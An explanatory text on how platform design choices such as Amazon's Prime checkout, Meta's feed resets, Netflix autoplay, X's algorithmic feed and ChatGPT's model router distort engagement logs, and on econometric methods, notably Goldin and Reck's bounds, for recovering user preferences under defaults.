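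Amazon also interrupted checkout with a page devoted to Prime. In 2018 its orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and a less conspicuous blue link read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Anyone who clicked the orange button joined Prime even if they then abandoned the order. In the log, that subscription would look like any other, and so would a renewal by someone who hadn't noticed the monthly charge.

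Cancelling was much slower. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* quotes the FTC's description of a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process, which Amazon had named Iliad. A button labelled "End Membership" only took the customer to the first of these pages. Vice also cites internal documents, obtained by Insider, showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. Anyone who saw only the monthly totals could have concluded that members had become happier with Prime.

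Amazon denied the allegations. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the trial began on September 22, 2025, and that the parties settled on its fourth day, after the judge had rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds but did not admit wrongdoing, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement* (2026). It must provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms during enrolment and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people.

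The refund rules had to pick out unwanted subscriptions from records, as any analyst of these subscriptions would. They do so by combining the design a person saw with what the person did afterwards. According to the FTC, American customers currently qualify if they joined through one of four named enrolment designs, or tried and failed to cancel online, between June 2019 and June 2025. They must also have used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period after enrolling.

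Both parts are informative, but light use is an imperfect sign of an unwanted subscription. Someone who joined by accident and ordered often could use free delivery dozens of times without knowing they were paying for it. Someone else may have joined deliberately for a single week of fast deliveries before Christmas.

The original order covered people who had used fewer than ten benefits in a year. Raising that threshold to 20 made millions more eligible, as CBS News' *Amazon Prime customers could get $200 refunds in expanded FTC deal* reports. A federal court approved the change in September 2026, partly to distribute the remaining money faster, so it isn't a new estimate of how many people Amazon had misled. Mint's *Amazon Prime users in US could get more cash* (2026) adds that Amazon had issued about $845 million by then, but consumers had accepted considerably less. Payments expire after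 60 days, and someone who missed one may still not have wanted to join Prime. Amazon is due to finish sending refunds by April 2027.

### A feed choice that did not last

A Dutch court considered a different kind of design in 2025. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling, the analysis of personal data to predict what someone will like. Facebook and Instagram had such feeds, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, complained that Meta made them hard to find and that the apps kept returning users to the profiled feed.

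On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a simple, direct way to choose a feed without profiling, and to preserve that choice when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The court considered the existing design a prohibited dark pattern. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day that Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million. The ruling was provisional because it came from summary proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

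Such resets can make a log give a misleading picture of what a user wants. Suppose a user always prefers friends' posts in chronological order and opens the app ten times a day. If the app opens with the profiled feed each time and the user switches only twice, 80% of the sessions will be in the feed they like less. A company could cite those sessions as evidence that people try the alternative and go back. The two switches are better evidence of this user's preference because each took effort, whereas in the other eight sessions the user just stayed in the feed the app opened with.

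The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Act, has pursued cases on both deceptive and addictive design. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X sold the blue tick, which users took as a sign of a verified account, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok could contest the finding before any final decision. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year, intended to address dark patterns and addictive design.

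The objection to addictive design is that people carry on out of habit for longer than they would like. It doesn't fit easily among the other dark patterns, because TikTok can start the next video without hiding an option or misleading anyone about what will happen. If the Commission is right, watch time is a poor measure of how much people value the service, even though they did watch for that long.

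### When everyone sees the same design

If Luguri and Strahilevitz had shown all their participants the aggressive version, they would have recorded 42% acceptance. They couldn't have told whether 42% of people wanted the plan or 11% wanted it and the design pushed about a third of the others into accepting. As with autoplay, a larger sample wouldn't have shown which explanation was right.

A default that varies at random between users is easier to correct for, because the data include choices made under each setting. When every user sees the same dark pattern, the analyst has to guess what they would have done without it.

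Companies often have data comparing a confusing page with a clear one, but only for a short time. They may test both, find that the confusing page brings in more subscribers and then show it to everyone. Data from the following years will contain only that design. According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon executives reversed changes in December 2020 that would have helped prevent unwanted enrolment. Sign-up rates before, during and after those changes could therefore help show how the design affected enrolment, provided that the analyst knew the dates and could allow for the Christmas shopping season.

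Comparisons between different designs on the same website are not always fair either. According to the complaint, which version of the checkout customers saw depended on factors such as whether they had already declined Prime. If people who had declined before saw a different page, their earlier reluctance would account for part of any difference in sign-ups between the pages.

Outside researchers can sometimes learn from a change that a court or regulator imposes. The Dutch order applies only in the Netherlands, so once Meta preserves feed choices there, researchers could compare Dutch users with similar Belgian ones before and after the change. The date of Amazon's settlement is a less convenient starting point because, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), Amazon says it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier.

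If no such change is available, the analyst has to look for evidence outside the original choice. Amazon surveyed people who had cancelled Prime, and some said they had never meant to join. The enrolment log couldn't provide that evidence, but the survey covered only people who had noticed the subscription and managed to cancel it, so it missed anyone who was still paying without knowing it.

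## How design changes move engagement data

Companies keep changing the services that produce behavioural logs. When Amazon changed its Prime pages, sign-ups could rise or fall even if shoppers wanted the same things as the week before. The effect of a design change can therefore look like a change in taste, and anyone who compares engagement data from two dates has to work out which one occurred.

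### Drift in the users, their behaviour and the system

The sociologist Matthew Salganik uses "drift" for changes in a data source that can be mistaken for changes in the world. In *Drifting*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, he distinguishes changes in who uses a system, in how people use it and in the system itself.

Population drift is a change in who uses the system. For example, the average age of social media users has risen since 2008. The population can also change within days. During the 2012 US presidential election, the share of political tweets written by women varied from day to day, so an apparent change of mood on Twitter could have been a change in who was tweeting.

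Behavioural drift is a change in how people use a system. During the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, many people stopped adding the protest hashtags to their tweets once everyone knew what the tweets were about. The protests continued and intensified, but a researcher who counted hashtags would have thought that people were losing interest. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci avoided this mistake because she was also there and interviewed protesters.

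System drift is a change in the service. Facebook has raised the maximum length of a status update over the years, so a study of whether people were writing longer updates would partly measure changes in that limit. Salganik quotes another sociologist, Otis Dudley Duncan: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". Outside researchers can't follow this advice, because they don't control the service.

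A simple sum helps to separate these changes. If an analyst divides users into groups, the average of any measure is

average = sum over groups of (group's share of users × group's own average)

Population drift changes each group's share of users, while behavioural drift and system drift change the averages within groups. An analyst can therefore check for population drift by following the same people over time, without knowing anything about the design. Telling behavioural drift from system drift is harder and usually requires knowing what the company changed and when. One kind of drift can also cause another, since a new feature may attract new users or give existing users a habit that outlasts the feature.

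### A jump in Netflix ratings

A company's employees can measure a platform effect with an A/B test, but outsiders rarely see the results. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, looked for another way to measure it. They took two old datasets in which behaviour seemed to change overnight and estimated the size of the jump with a method called regression discontinuity. In its simplest form, the model is:

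Y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂·1(x > c) + β₃·x·1(x > c) + ε

Y is the measure on a given day, such as the average rating, x is the date, and c is the date of the suspected change. The term 1(x > c) equals 1 after that date and 0 before it, so the model fits one straight line to the earlier days and another to the later ones. β₂ and β₃ let the later line have a different height and slope, and if both are zero, there is no discontinuity. ε is the variation that the lines don't explain. If the analyst counts dates from the change, so that c is zero, then β₂ is the gap between the two lines at the change, which is the estimated effect.

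The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued if the company had changed nothing. This is reasonable over a few days, because the tastes of thousands of people rarely change together overnight. The method doesn't rule out the possibility that another event on the same date affected the data.

The Netflix data came from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how customers would rate films from one to five stars, and covers ratings from 1999 to 2005. Malik and Pfeffer averaged the ratings for each day from January 2000 and found a jump on or around March 12, 2004. Straight lines fitted these averages badly, so they fitted a smooth curve on each side of the date. The average had been about 3.44 stars before the jump. It rose by between 0.118 and 0.126 stars, depending on how many neighbouring days they smoothed over, which is about 3% of the distance between one star and five.

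They then repeated the test with every other day as the supposed date of the change. They counted a jump as clear if the range holding the middle 90% of daily averages before the date did not overlap with the same range after it. Apart from March 12, only March 10, 11 and 13 passed. The spread may be noise, or Netflix may have introduced the change gradually. With much less or much more smoothing, the test flagged many unrelated dates, and they reported only the settings at which it worked well. So the size of the jump is probably less certain than the closeness of the estimates suggests.

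In 2009, Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won the contest, considered three explanations for the jump. New customers might have been more generous, but he found the same rise among people who had rated films both before and after it, so new customers could not explain all of it. Netflix might also have got better at recommending films that people liked. To test this, Koren separated each rating into a baseline and a part that depended on how well the film suited the person. That part rose smoothly, consistent with gradual improvements in the recommendations, but the baseline jumped.

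His remaining explanation was that Netflix had changed the words beside the stars. He made up an example in which five stars might have gone from "superb movie" to "loved it". Someone can love a film without thinking it superb, so the same opinion could produce a higher number. Decades of survey research make this plausible, but it is still a guess. Malik and Pfeffer found no public record of a change in March 2004, and Netflix did not respond when they asked.

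An analyst who treated the ratings as a measure of taste would have concluded that Netflix customers suddenly enjoyed films more. The same mistake can distort comparisons between films. Suppose one film averages 3.50 stars, all from 2003, and another averages 3.55, all from 2005. Subtracting 0.12 from the 2005 average gives 3.43, which reverses the order. A model trained on the raw ratings would recommend the wrong film.

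Subtracting 0.12 from every later rating may not be enough, because a platform change can affect films differently, as Malik and Pfeffer point out. If the labels did change, customers were answering slightly different questions before and after March 2004, so neither period contains the "true" ratings.

### New friendships on Facebook

In the other dataset, Malik and Pfeffer knew what had changed. On March 26, 2008, Facebook introduced "People You May Know", which suggests users to add as friends. Other researchers had collected a record of friendships in Facebook's New Orleans network by starting from one user and following links outwards, and estimated that they had reached 52% of the network's users. After Malik and Pfeffer removed repeated rows, the record contained about 615,000 friendships with a date.

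Before the feature, users in the data made an average of 314 new friendships a day. The estimated jump was between 201 and 319 a day (64% to 102%), depending on the smoothing. Malik and Pfeffer summarise this as nearly doubling the rate, which is fair for most of the range but overstates the lower end. A different model gave an estimate of 356, but it did badly when they tested it on dates when nothing had happened.

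The feature also changed which people became friends. When two people add each other, they form a triangle with each friend they already share, so the number of triangles per new friendship is roughly the number of friends a new pair has in common. This number was 6.03 before the change and rose by 3.85, or about 64%, which makes sense if Facebook was mostly suggesting friends of friends.

An earlier study by Matteo Zignani and colleagues found that about 60% of the increase consisted of links that could have formed more than six months earlier. Many of these pairs had probably known each other for some time, and the suggestion gave them a reason to record the connection. Someone who took the data as a record of sociability would instead have concluded that people in New Orleans became far more outgoing in a single week, and that their social circles became more closed at the same time.

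The lower count of friendships from before Facebook suggested friends was incomplete, because it left out acquaintances whom nobody had got round to adding. The suggestions can also change people's relationships as well as the count of them. Friends on Facebook see more of each other's activity, so two people who accept a suggestion may start talking. No correction to the old data would separate these two effects.

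The estimate applies only to the days around the launch. It can't show how many extra friendships existed a year later, since the feature may have sped up some that would have formed anyway. It also depends on someone noticing the date. The researchers who collected the data did not mention the March 2008 jump, although they attributed a later rise in wall posts to a redesign that July.

### Switching off autoplay

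A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems, because both groups are observed over the same weeks. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* tested autoplay, which Netflix turns on by default with a five-second countdown. Viewers can turn it off only on the website, but the change applies to all their devices. In the study, 92% of participants usually watched on a smart TV.

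The researchers recruited 76 American adults in the summer of 2023. All of them watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never switched autoplay off. A random half switched it off for 10 to 17 days. The researchers compared each group's viewing with its own previous six months, and then compared the two changes:

effect = (change in the group without autoplay) − (change in the group with autoplay)

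| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of switching autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between videos in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No significant change |

Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part reminded them of Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The first row therefore does not show a fall from 50 minutes to 29. Sessions did get shorter in absolute terms. People seem to have returned to Netflix about as often but stopped watching sooner.

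Some of the lost minutes may have played while nobody was watching. Netflix's viewing history records what it played, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep. If someone falls asleep during an episode with autoplay on, Netflix can play and log several more. Switching autoplay off removes those extra hours from the log without changing how much the person watches.

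The participants were divided on whether they wanted the feature. Before the study, 62% disagreed that they liked Netflix to continue automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched it off planned to switch it back on, mostly because it was convenient. One explained that it was what they had had for a while. About a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided. These proportions come from only 38 people. The study also excluded anyone who had already turned autoplay off, so it probably understates opposition among subscribers in general.

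In the six-month histories, trailers, previews and other promotional clips made up 46% of the viewings Netflix recorded but less than 2% of the viewing time. An analyst who counted every play as a choice would count nearly as many promotional clips as programmes, including some clips that Netflix had started itself.

Removing a feature designed to hold attention doesn't always reduce viewing. *SwitchTube* (2026) tested versions of a video app, each for a week. The median time spent was longer in Focus, which had no recommendations, than in Explore, which opened with popular videos, although the researchers had expected the opposite. People started more videos in Explore but spent more time on each one in Focus, so which version was more engaging depends on whether engagement is measured in plays or minutes. One possible reason is that people who have to search for a video choose one they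 want to finish.

The effect also depends on what is recommended. In Kim and Lee's experiment, recommending similar videos moved all four measures towards longer sessions, with the largest relative change in total watch time per session.

### Chronological and algorithmic feeds

Social media companies choose the order in which posts appear. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed ranks posts by a prediction about the user, and may add posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Many platforms make the algorithmic feed the default, so which posts people click on depends partly on which ones the ranking system put at the top.

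During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Meta was also adjusting its ranking around the election, so the algorithmic feed in the comparison was slightly different from the usual one. The result suggests that a feed's order can affect engagement considerably without affecting what people think, at least over a few months.

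Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

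| Feed before the experiment | Used X no less than before, if assigned to stay | Used X no less than before, if assigned to switch | Effect of switching on overall engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 76.8% | 82.1% | +0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25) |
| Algorithmic | 80.5% | 78.9% | −0.06 standard deviations (−0.12 to 0.01) |

Switching the algorithm on raised engagement, while switching it off had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The engagement data come from survey answers about use of X, not from X's logs. The estimates also include people who did not keep to their assigned feed, though about 85% of participants said they kept to it always or most of the time. The effect of actually using the other feed is therefore probably somewhat larger.

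The political effects depended more on the direction of the switch. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, while those who switched away from it showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed probably explain this difference. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following these accounts after they switch the algorithm off, so the posts still appear in their chronological feed.

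A chronological feed may not be a neutral baseline. The user chose the accounts in it, but an algorithm may have introduced many of them. An experiment that removes a feature can also underestimate the feature's effects, because some of them persist after the removal. This may be why the 2020 experiments found no political change.

However, one weakness of comparing switching on with switching off is that the researchers randomly assigned users' new feed but not their original one. Most users who started on the chronological feed had presumably left the default on purpose, and they may respond differently from people who never changed it. The intervals for engagement are also wide enough that the two effects could be the same size in opposite directions.

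The label "algorithmic" also covers more than one treatment. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) notes that large field experiments with feed algorithms have both increased and decreased polarization. Its own experiment used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed. This altered affective polarization, which is how people feel about the other party compared with their own. Two users whose logs both record "For you", X's name for its algorithmic feed, could see posts in very different orders.

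### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI changed a ChatGPT default, affecting many more people than any of these experiments did. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, so they take longer. Until then, users who wanted one usually had to pick it from a menu. With the release of GPT-5 on August 7, ChatGPT began to determine automatically whether a question needed reasoning. Three days later, Sam Altman said that the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on Plus (quoted in Willison, 2025).

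These are increases of at least sevenfold and more than threefold. Willison took them as a sign of how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o, a fair reading of the earlier figures. It is much less clear how much of the increases came from the new default.

The menu and the models changed on the same day as the default. Willison also reports that old conversations with o3, a reasoning model, now opened in GPT-5's reasoning version, so some people kept using reasoning without a new choice by them or the router. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*, OpenAI at first sharply cut paying customers' limit on reasoning requests, then raised it to as many as 3,000 messages a week. Any of these changes alone could have affected Altman's figures.

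All three kinds of drift were probably present. A well-publicised launch can bring in people who would not otherwise use ChatGPT that day and lead regular users to try harder questions. Altman gave no comparison group to help separate these effects from the router's, and three days is too short to tell novelty from habit. The percentages also depend on who had access, as does the 0.1% that OpenAI later gave for GPT-4o.

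Altman counted users per day, not messages, which may make the router's effect look larger than it was. If the router sends each message to a reasoning model with probability r, a person who sends n messages in a day will use one with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1% and n is 7, this is about 7%. So the figure for free users could have arisen even if 99 of every 100 messages still went to the fast model. The figure also combines people who actively chose reasoning with people who got it without asking.

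For a clean test, OpenAI would have had to give the router to a random group of users and the manual menu to the rest, with the same models and limits for everyone. It may have done so privately. The public figures suggest that a default can greatly change how many people encounter a feature, but they don't show how many wanted it.

OpenAI later withdrew much of the automatic routing, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record:

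| Date | What changed | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | The service decides when to use reasoning | Accounts with GPT-5 |
| Later in August 2025 | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking | ChatGPT users |
| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching ends and the fast model becomes the default | Free and Go, a cheap paid plan |
| March 17, 2026 | Automatic switching moves to a "Configure" menu | Plus and other paid plans |
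| June 10, 2026 | Users can turn automatic switching on or off in general settings | Plus and Pro |

OpenAI said it had removed routing for Free and Go users "to maximize choice", and these users could still select reasoning from a menu. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people expect faster answers to be better and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise. If many users did dislike the wait, some of those in Altman's 7% had been given reasoning they would have refused. But a company that wanted to save money would have made the same change, so the rollback is weak evidence about what users preferred.

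The December change could have served as a reverse test of the default, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day. Plus users also received GPT-5.2 but kept automatic switching, so an analyst inside the company could partly separate the two effects by subtracting the change in Plus users' behaviour from the change in free users' behaviour. This would remove the new model's effect if the model affected both groups alike. The release notes give no usage figures for either group.

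After the March redesign, automatic switching was on by default if the user's last chat had used Auto, so two people who opened the same menu on the same day could start with different settings. In June, OpenAI also renamed the reasoning levels. For instance, "Thinking Standard" became "Medium", so a count that treated the two names as separate options would show one disappearing and the other becoming popular overnight.

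What a setting does can change while its label stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought at its Standard and Light levels. It said it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended level by mistake, and restored it on February 4 in a note that disclosed the January changes. Someone who selected Extended every day that winter would show the same setting throughout the log, but for more than three weeks the model spent less time on their questions. If they asked more follow-up questions in late January, an analyst without the February note could easily have concluded that they had become more curious.

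## Estimating preferences when the default is known

An analyst can learn from OpenAI's release notes which default ChatGPT users had on a given date. It is harder to work out how many of them would have ended up with the same setting under a different default. Economists have a method for estimating this, and for inferring what people prefer, from records in which each person chose only once. The method needs data collected under two defaults and relies on four assumptions, some of which often fail online.

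### Choices with frames

In the standard economic model, a person's choice depends only on the menu of options. *(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) makes choice depend on both the menu, A, and the frame, f, such as which option is the default.

In one model of defaults, a person values each option a at u(a) and gives the default x a bonus, β(x). The person keeps the default if u(x) + β(x) is at least as large as u(a) for every other option, and otherwise takes the option with the highest u. Suppose someone values keeping their data private at 5 and sharing it at 6, and the bonus is 2. They will keep it private if that is the default (7 against 6) and share it if sharing is the default. If they valued sharing at 8 instead, they would share under either default.

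An observer who can't see the frame knows only which options a person sometimes chooses from a menu. The person who values sharing at 6 prefers to share, but looks indifferent because they sometimes share and sometimes don't. Salant and Rubinstein show that such data can be completely uninformative. For instance, if enough advertising can make a person choose anything, they will sometimes choose each option on the menu, whatever they prefer.

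Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently developed a similar framework. They call a feature an ancillary condition if it may affect behaviour but should not count when someone else evaluates the outcome. To identify these conditions, they suggest asking what would change if another person made the decision. A red car is still red whoever chooses it, so its colour is a feature of the option. A condition of the act of choosing, such as its timing or which option the screen shows as the default, doesn't carry over to another person's decision.

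Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. If the person picks x under one default and y under another, the rule doesn't rank them. The ranking never forms a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so a finite menu always has at least one option that nothing else beats. Analysts may exclude some situations before applying the rule, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, but Bernheim and Rangel want them to justify each exclusion. An analyst could, for example, leave out subscriptions that began on a deceptive checkout page.

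The rule is difficult to apply to a behavioural log because it requires choices by the same person under several frames, and most users face a setting under only one default. It also gives no ranking of the options for the people the default affects, because their choices reverse when the default changes.

### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck addressed both problems in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) by comparing groups of people who faced different defaults. Their main example is a hypothetical internet company that wants to use customers' data to target advertising. In the example, 40% of customers give permission under opt-in and 65% under opt-out.

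Let D be 0 under opt-in and 1 under opt-out. For customer i, Yᵢ(0) is the choice they would make under opt-in and Yᵢ(1) the choice under opt-out, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. The company sees only one of these. Yᵢ* is the option the customer prefers, which the company never sees. Y(0) and Y(1) are the shares of customers who say yes under each default, here 0.40 and 0.65. A consistent chooser would make the same choice under both defaults, so Yᵢ(0) = Yᵢ(1).

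| Assumption | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Frame separability | The default doesn't change which option a customer prefers, so Yᵢ* doesn't depend on D |
| Frame exogeneity | The default a customer faced is unrelated to what they would choose under either default |
| Consistency | A customer who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option |
| Frame monotonicity | Nobody says yes under opt-in but no under opt-out, so Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0) |

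Under frame separability, a default can make an option more troublesome to choose, as long as it doesn't change which option people would rather end up with. Goldin and Reck contrast such a default with the season, which leads someone to choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season isn't a frame because it changes what the person wants.

Together, these assumptions explain why someone who chooses against the default reveals a preference. A customer who gave permission under opt-in would, by monotonicity, also have given it under opt-out. They are therefore a consistent chooser, and by the consistency assumption they prefer to share their data. By the same reasoning, a customer who refused under opt-out prefers to keep their data private. A customer who went along with the default could be a consistent chooser who happened to get the default they wanted, or someone who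 would have accepted either default.

### What the two consent rates imply

Exogeneity means that the two groups of customers are alike apart from the default. The 40% who said yes under opt-in therefore represent the share of all customers who would say yes under either default, and the 35% who said no under opt-out represent the share who would say no under either. The remaining 25% follow the default.

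| Type of customer | Choice under opt-in | Choice under opt-out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Follows the default | No | Yes | 25% |
| Never shares | No | No | 35% |

The share of consistent choosers is Y(0) + 1 − Y(1), or 0.40 + 0.35 = 75%. Among them, the share who prefer to say yes is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 53%

For the whole population, the assumptions give only a range for the share of customers who prefer sharing. That share is 40% if none of the people who follow the default prefer sharing, and 65% if all of them do. These limits are the two consent rates, so a weaker default effect gives a narrower range.

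The 2002 experiment on health surveys allows a rough check because some participants had to answer with nothing preselected. With positive wording and buttons, the consent rates under the two defaults (59.9% and 89.2%) imply that about 71% of participants were consistent choosers, and that 85% of those wanted to be contacted. Without a default, 88.5% agreed, which is within the predicted range but near its top. With negative wording, the formula implies that 66% were consistent choosers, and the 70.8% who agreed without a default are again within the range.

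The method therefore did reasonably well at predicting what people would choose without a default. But it did not remove the effect of wording, since the estimates of 85% and 66% come from the same question worded in two ways. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because with about 39 people in each group, the standard error of the 85% estimate is around six points. In Goldin and Reck's example, with 1,000 customers under each default, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, so in a large log the assumptions are usually a bigger source of doubt than the sample size.

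### Rollouts that are not random

Assigning defaults at random in an A/B test satisfies frame exogeneity. But companies often change a default for everyone on a particular date, or only for new accounts or one country. If a company makes a setting opt-out for new accounts but leaves it opt-in for old ones, comparing the two groups also compares people who joined late with people who joined early.

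The method can still work if the analyst can estimate what one group would have done under the other default. In an appendix, Goldin and Reck describe how to do this with a comparison group that kept the old default. Suppose a company switches France from opt-in to opt-out but leaves Belgium on opt-in. French consent rises from 40% to 68%, while Belgian consent rises from 30% to 33%. If French consent would also have risen by three percentage points without the switch, then Y(0) for France is 43%, and about 57% of the consistent choosers there prefer sharing. This result applies only to French customers, and it would be wrong if, for example, a French newspaper had campaigned against the company that month.

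They also suggest comparing people with the same observed characteristics. At Amazon's checkout, for instance, an analyst could limit the comparison to customers with the same history of declining Prime. But this works only if some customers with the same history saw different pages.

### Users who resist defaults

Monotonicity fails if some people, whom Goldin and Reck call frame-defiers, reject an option because it is the default. Some registered organ donors in the Netherlands did this when they switched to a refusal after the country adopted opt-out. Online, a user might tick an empty box to share their data but object to finding it already ticked.

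Without monotonicity, the range for the share of the whole population who prefer sharing in the privacy example widens from 40–65% to 5–100%. The 35% who refused under opt-out could all be defiers, who would have said yes under opt-in. Then only five of the 40 percentage points of consent under opt-in would come from people who always share. Everyone else would choose differently under the two defaults, so their choices would not reveal their preferences, and anywhere from none to all of them could prefer sharing.

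Even if a majority chooses the same option under both defaults, most people may prefer the other. If 60% said yes under opt-in and 70% under opt-out, up to 30% could be defiers, and as few as 30% might prefer sharing. The estimate for consistent choosers is more robust to defiers, because they make both consistent groups look larger by the same amount and so pull the estimate towards one half. In the privacy example, the true share among consistent choosers could therefore be higher than 53% but not lower.

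These are extreme cases, and analysts often have reason to think defiers are rare. If a share d of customers are defiers, the range becomes Y(0) − d to Y(1) + d, limited to 0–100%. If 5% of customers were defiers, the range would widen from 40–65% to 35–70%, which is still informative.

Analysts can partly test for defiers by splitting users into groups. If any group consents less under opt-out than under opt-in, by more than chance would explain, monotonicity is false. Goldin and Reck found no such group in their pension data. A group could still pass the test while containing defiers, as long as people who followed the default outnumbered them.

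### Defaults that inform, and errors that persist

Frame separability fails when people treat the default as advice, because their preferences may then depend on the default, leaving no single Yᵢ* to estimate.

The effect of a default on users' choices probably varies between companies. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that defaults were more informative when the interests of the person setting them were closer to those of the person choosing. Whether people accepted a default depended on this alignment and on how good their own information was. In another experiment, people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice.

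Goldin and Reck argue that the default's role as advice was not important at the firm in their pension data. When the firm began enrolling new staff at a default contribution rate, existing employees did not move their own contributions to that rate, as they might have if they had seen it as a recommendation. An analyst of online logs could make the same check when a new default applies only to new accounts. If existing users hear about it and change their settings to match, the default is probably acting as advice.

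A redesign can change the options as well as the default. Users had different options before and after Google separated Gemini's chat history from AI training, so the formula wouldn't apply to a comparison of refusals across that change, even if Google had also changed the default.

The consistency assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every default. In the survey experiment, anyone who missed the "NOT" in "Do NOT notify me" under both defaults would count as a consistent chooser who didn't want to be contacted. The formula can remove only the effect of something that varies in the data. If every user sees a confusing label or a brightly coloured "Accept" button, its effect remains in the estimate.

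An analyst can handle several frames at once if they all varied. Goldin and Reck propose comparing the combination that pushes people most towards yes with the one that pushes them most towards no. In the 2002 experiment with buttons, consent was 89.2% with the positive wording and "yes" preselected, and 44.2% with the negative wording and "no" preselected. Consistent choosers therefore make up 55% of participants, and about 80% of them wanted contact. But the method requires each frame to push in the same direction whatever the other frames are. In the version with a tick box, the negative wording increased consent instead of reducing it. If the form of the question had also varied, the analyst could not have said which wording pushed people towards yes.

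### The people who follow the default

To get from a range to a single number for the population, the analyst needs to know how the people who follow the default differ from the consistent choosers. The correction has the same form as the one for users who opt out of AI training. In Goldin and Reck's notation, where C is 1 for consistent choosers and 0 for everyone else, and E means the average over the population,

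E[Y*] = E[Y* | C = 1] − cov(Y*, C) / E[C]

So 53% is correct for the population if consistency is unrelated to preference, but too high if consistent choosers are more likely than others to prefer sharing.

Consistency might be related to preference for at least two reasons. People with more education or experience, for example, may be less sensitive to defaults in general and also have different tastes. Alternatively, people may ignore a default only when enough is at stake for them, as in Felder and Abbasi's model of donor registration. In that case, the people who follow the default have weak preferences and may be more evenly divided than those who ignore it.

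*Different defaults affect different groups differently* reports a randomised survey experiment on Dutch pension savings. Making it the default to suspend contributions for three years, or to double them for three years, raised the share choosing that option by 22 percentage points in each case. But the suspension default had the strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default mostly affected patient, non-procrastinating and especially impulsive people. The consistent choosers in a log may therefore be unrepresentative in a way that depends on which defaults the company tried.

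One remedy is to apply the formula to each group of people who share the same observed traits, then average the results, weighting each by the group's share of the population. Suppose half of the customers in the privacy example are new. Among new customers, consent is 20% under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. Among established customers, it is 60% under both. Overall consent is still 40% under opt-in and 65% under opt-out.

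| Customers | Y(0) | Y(1) | Consistent choosers | Of those, prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Established | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| All | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |

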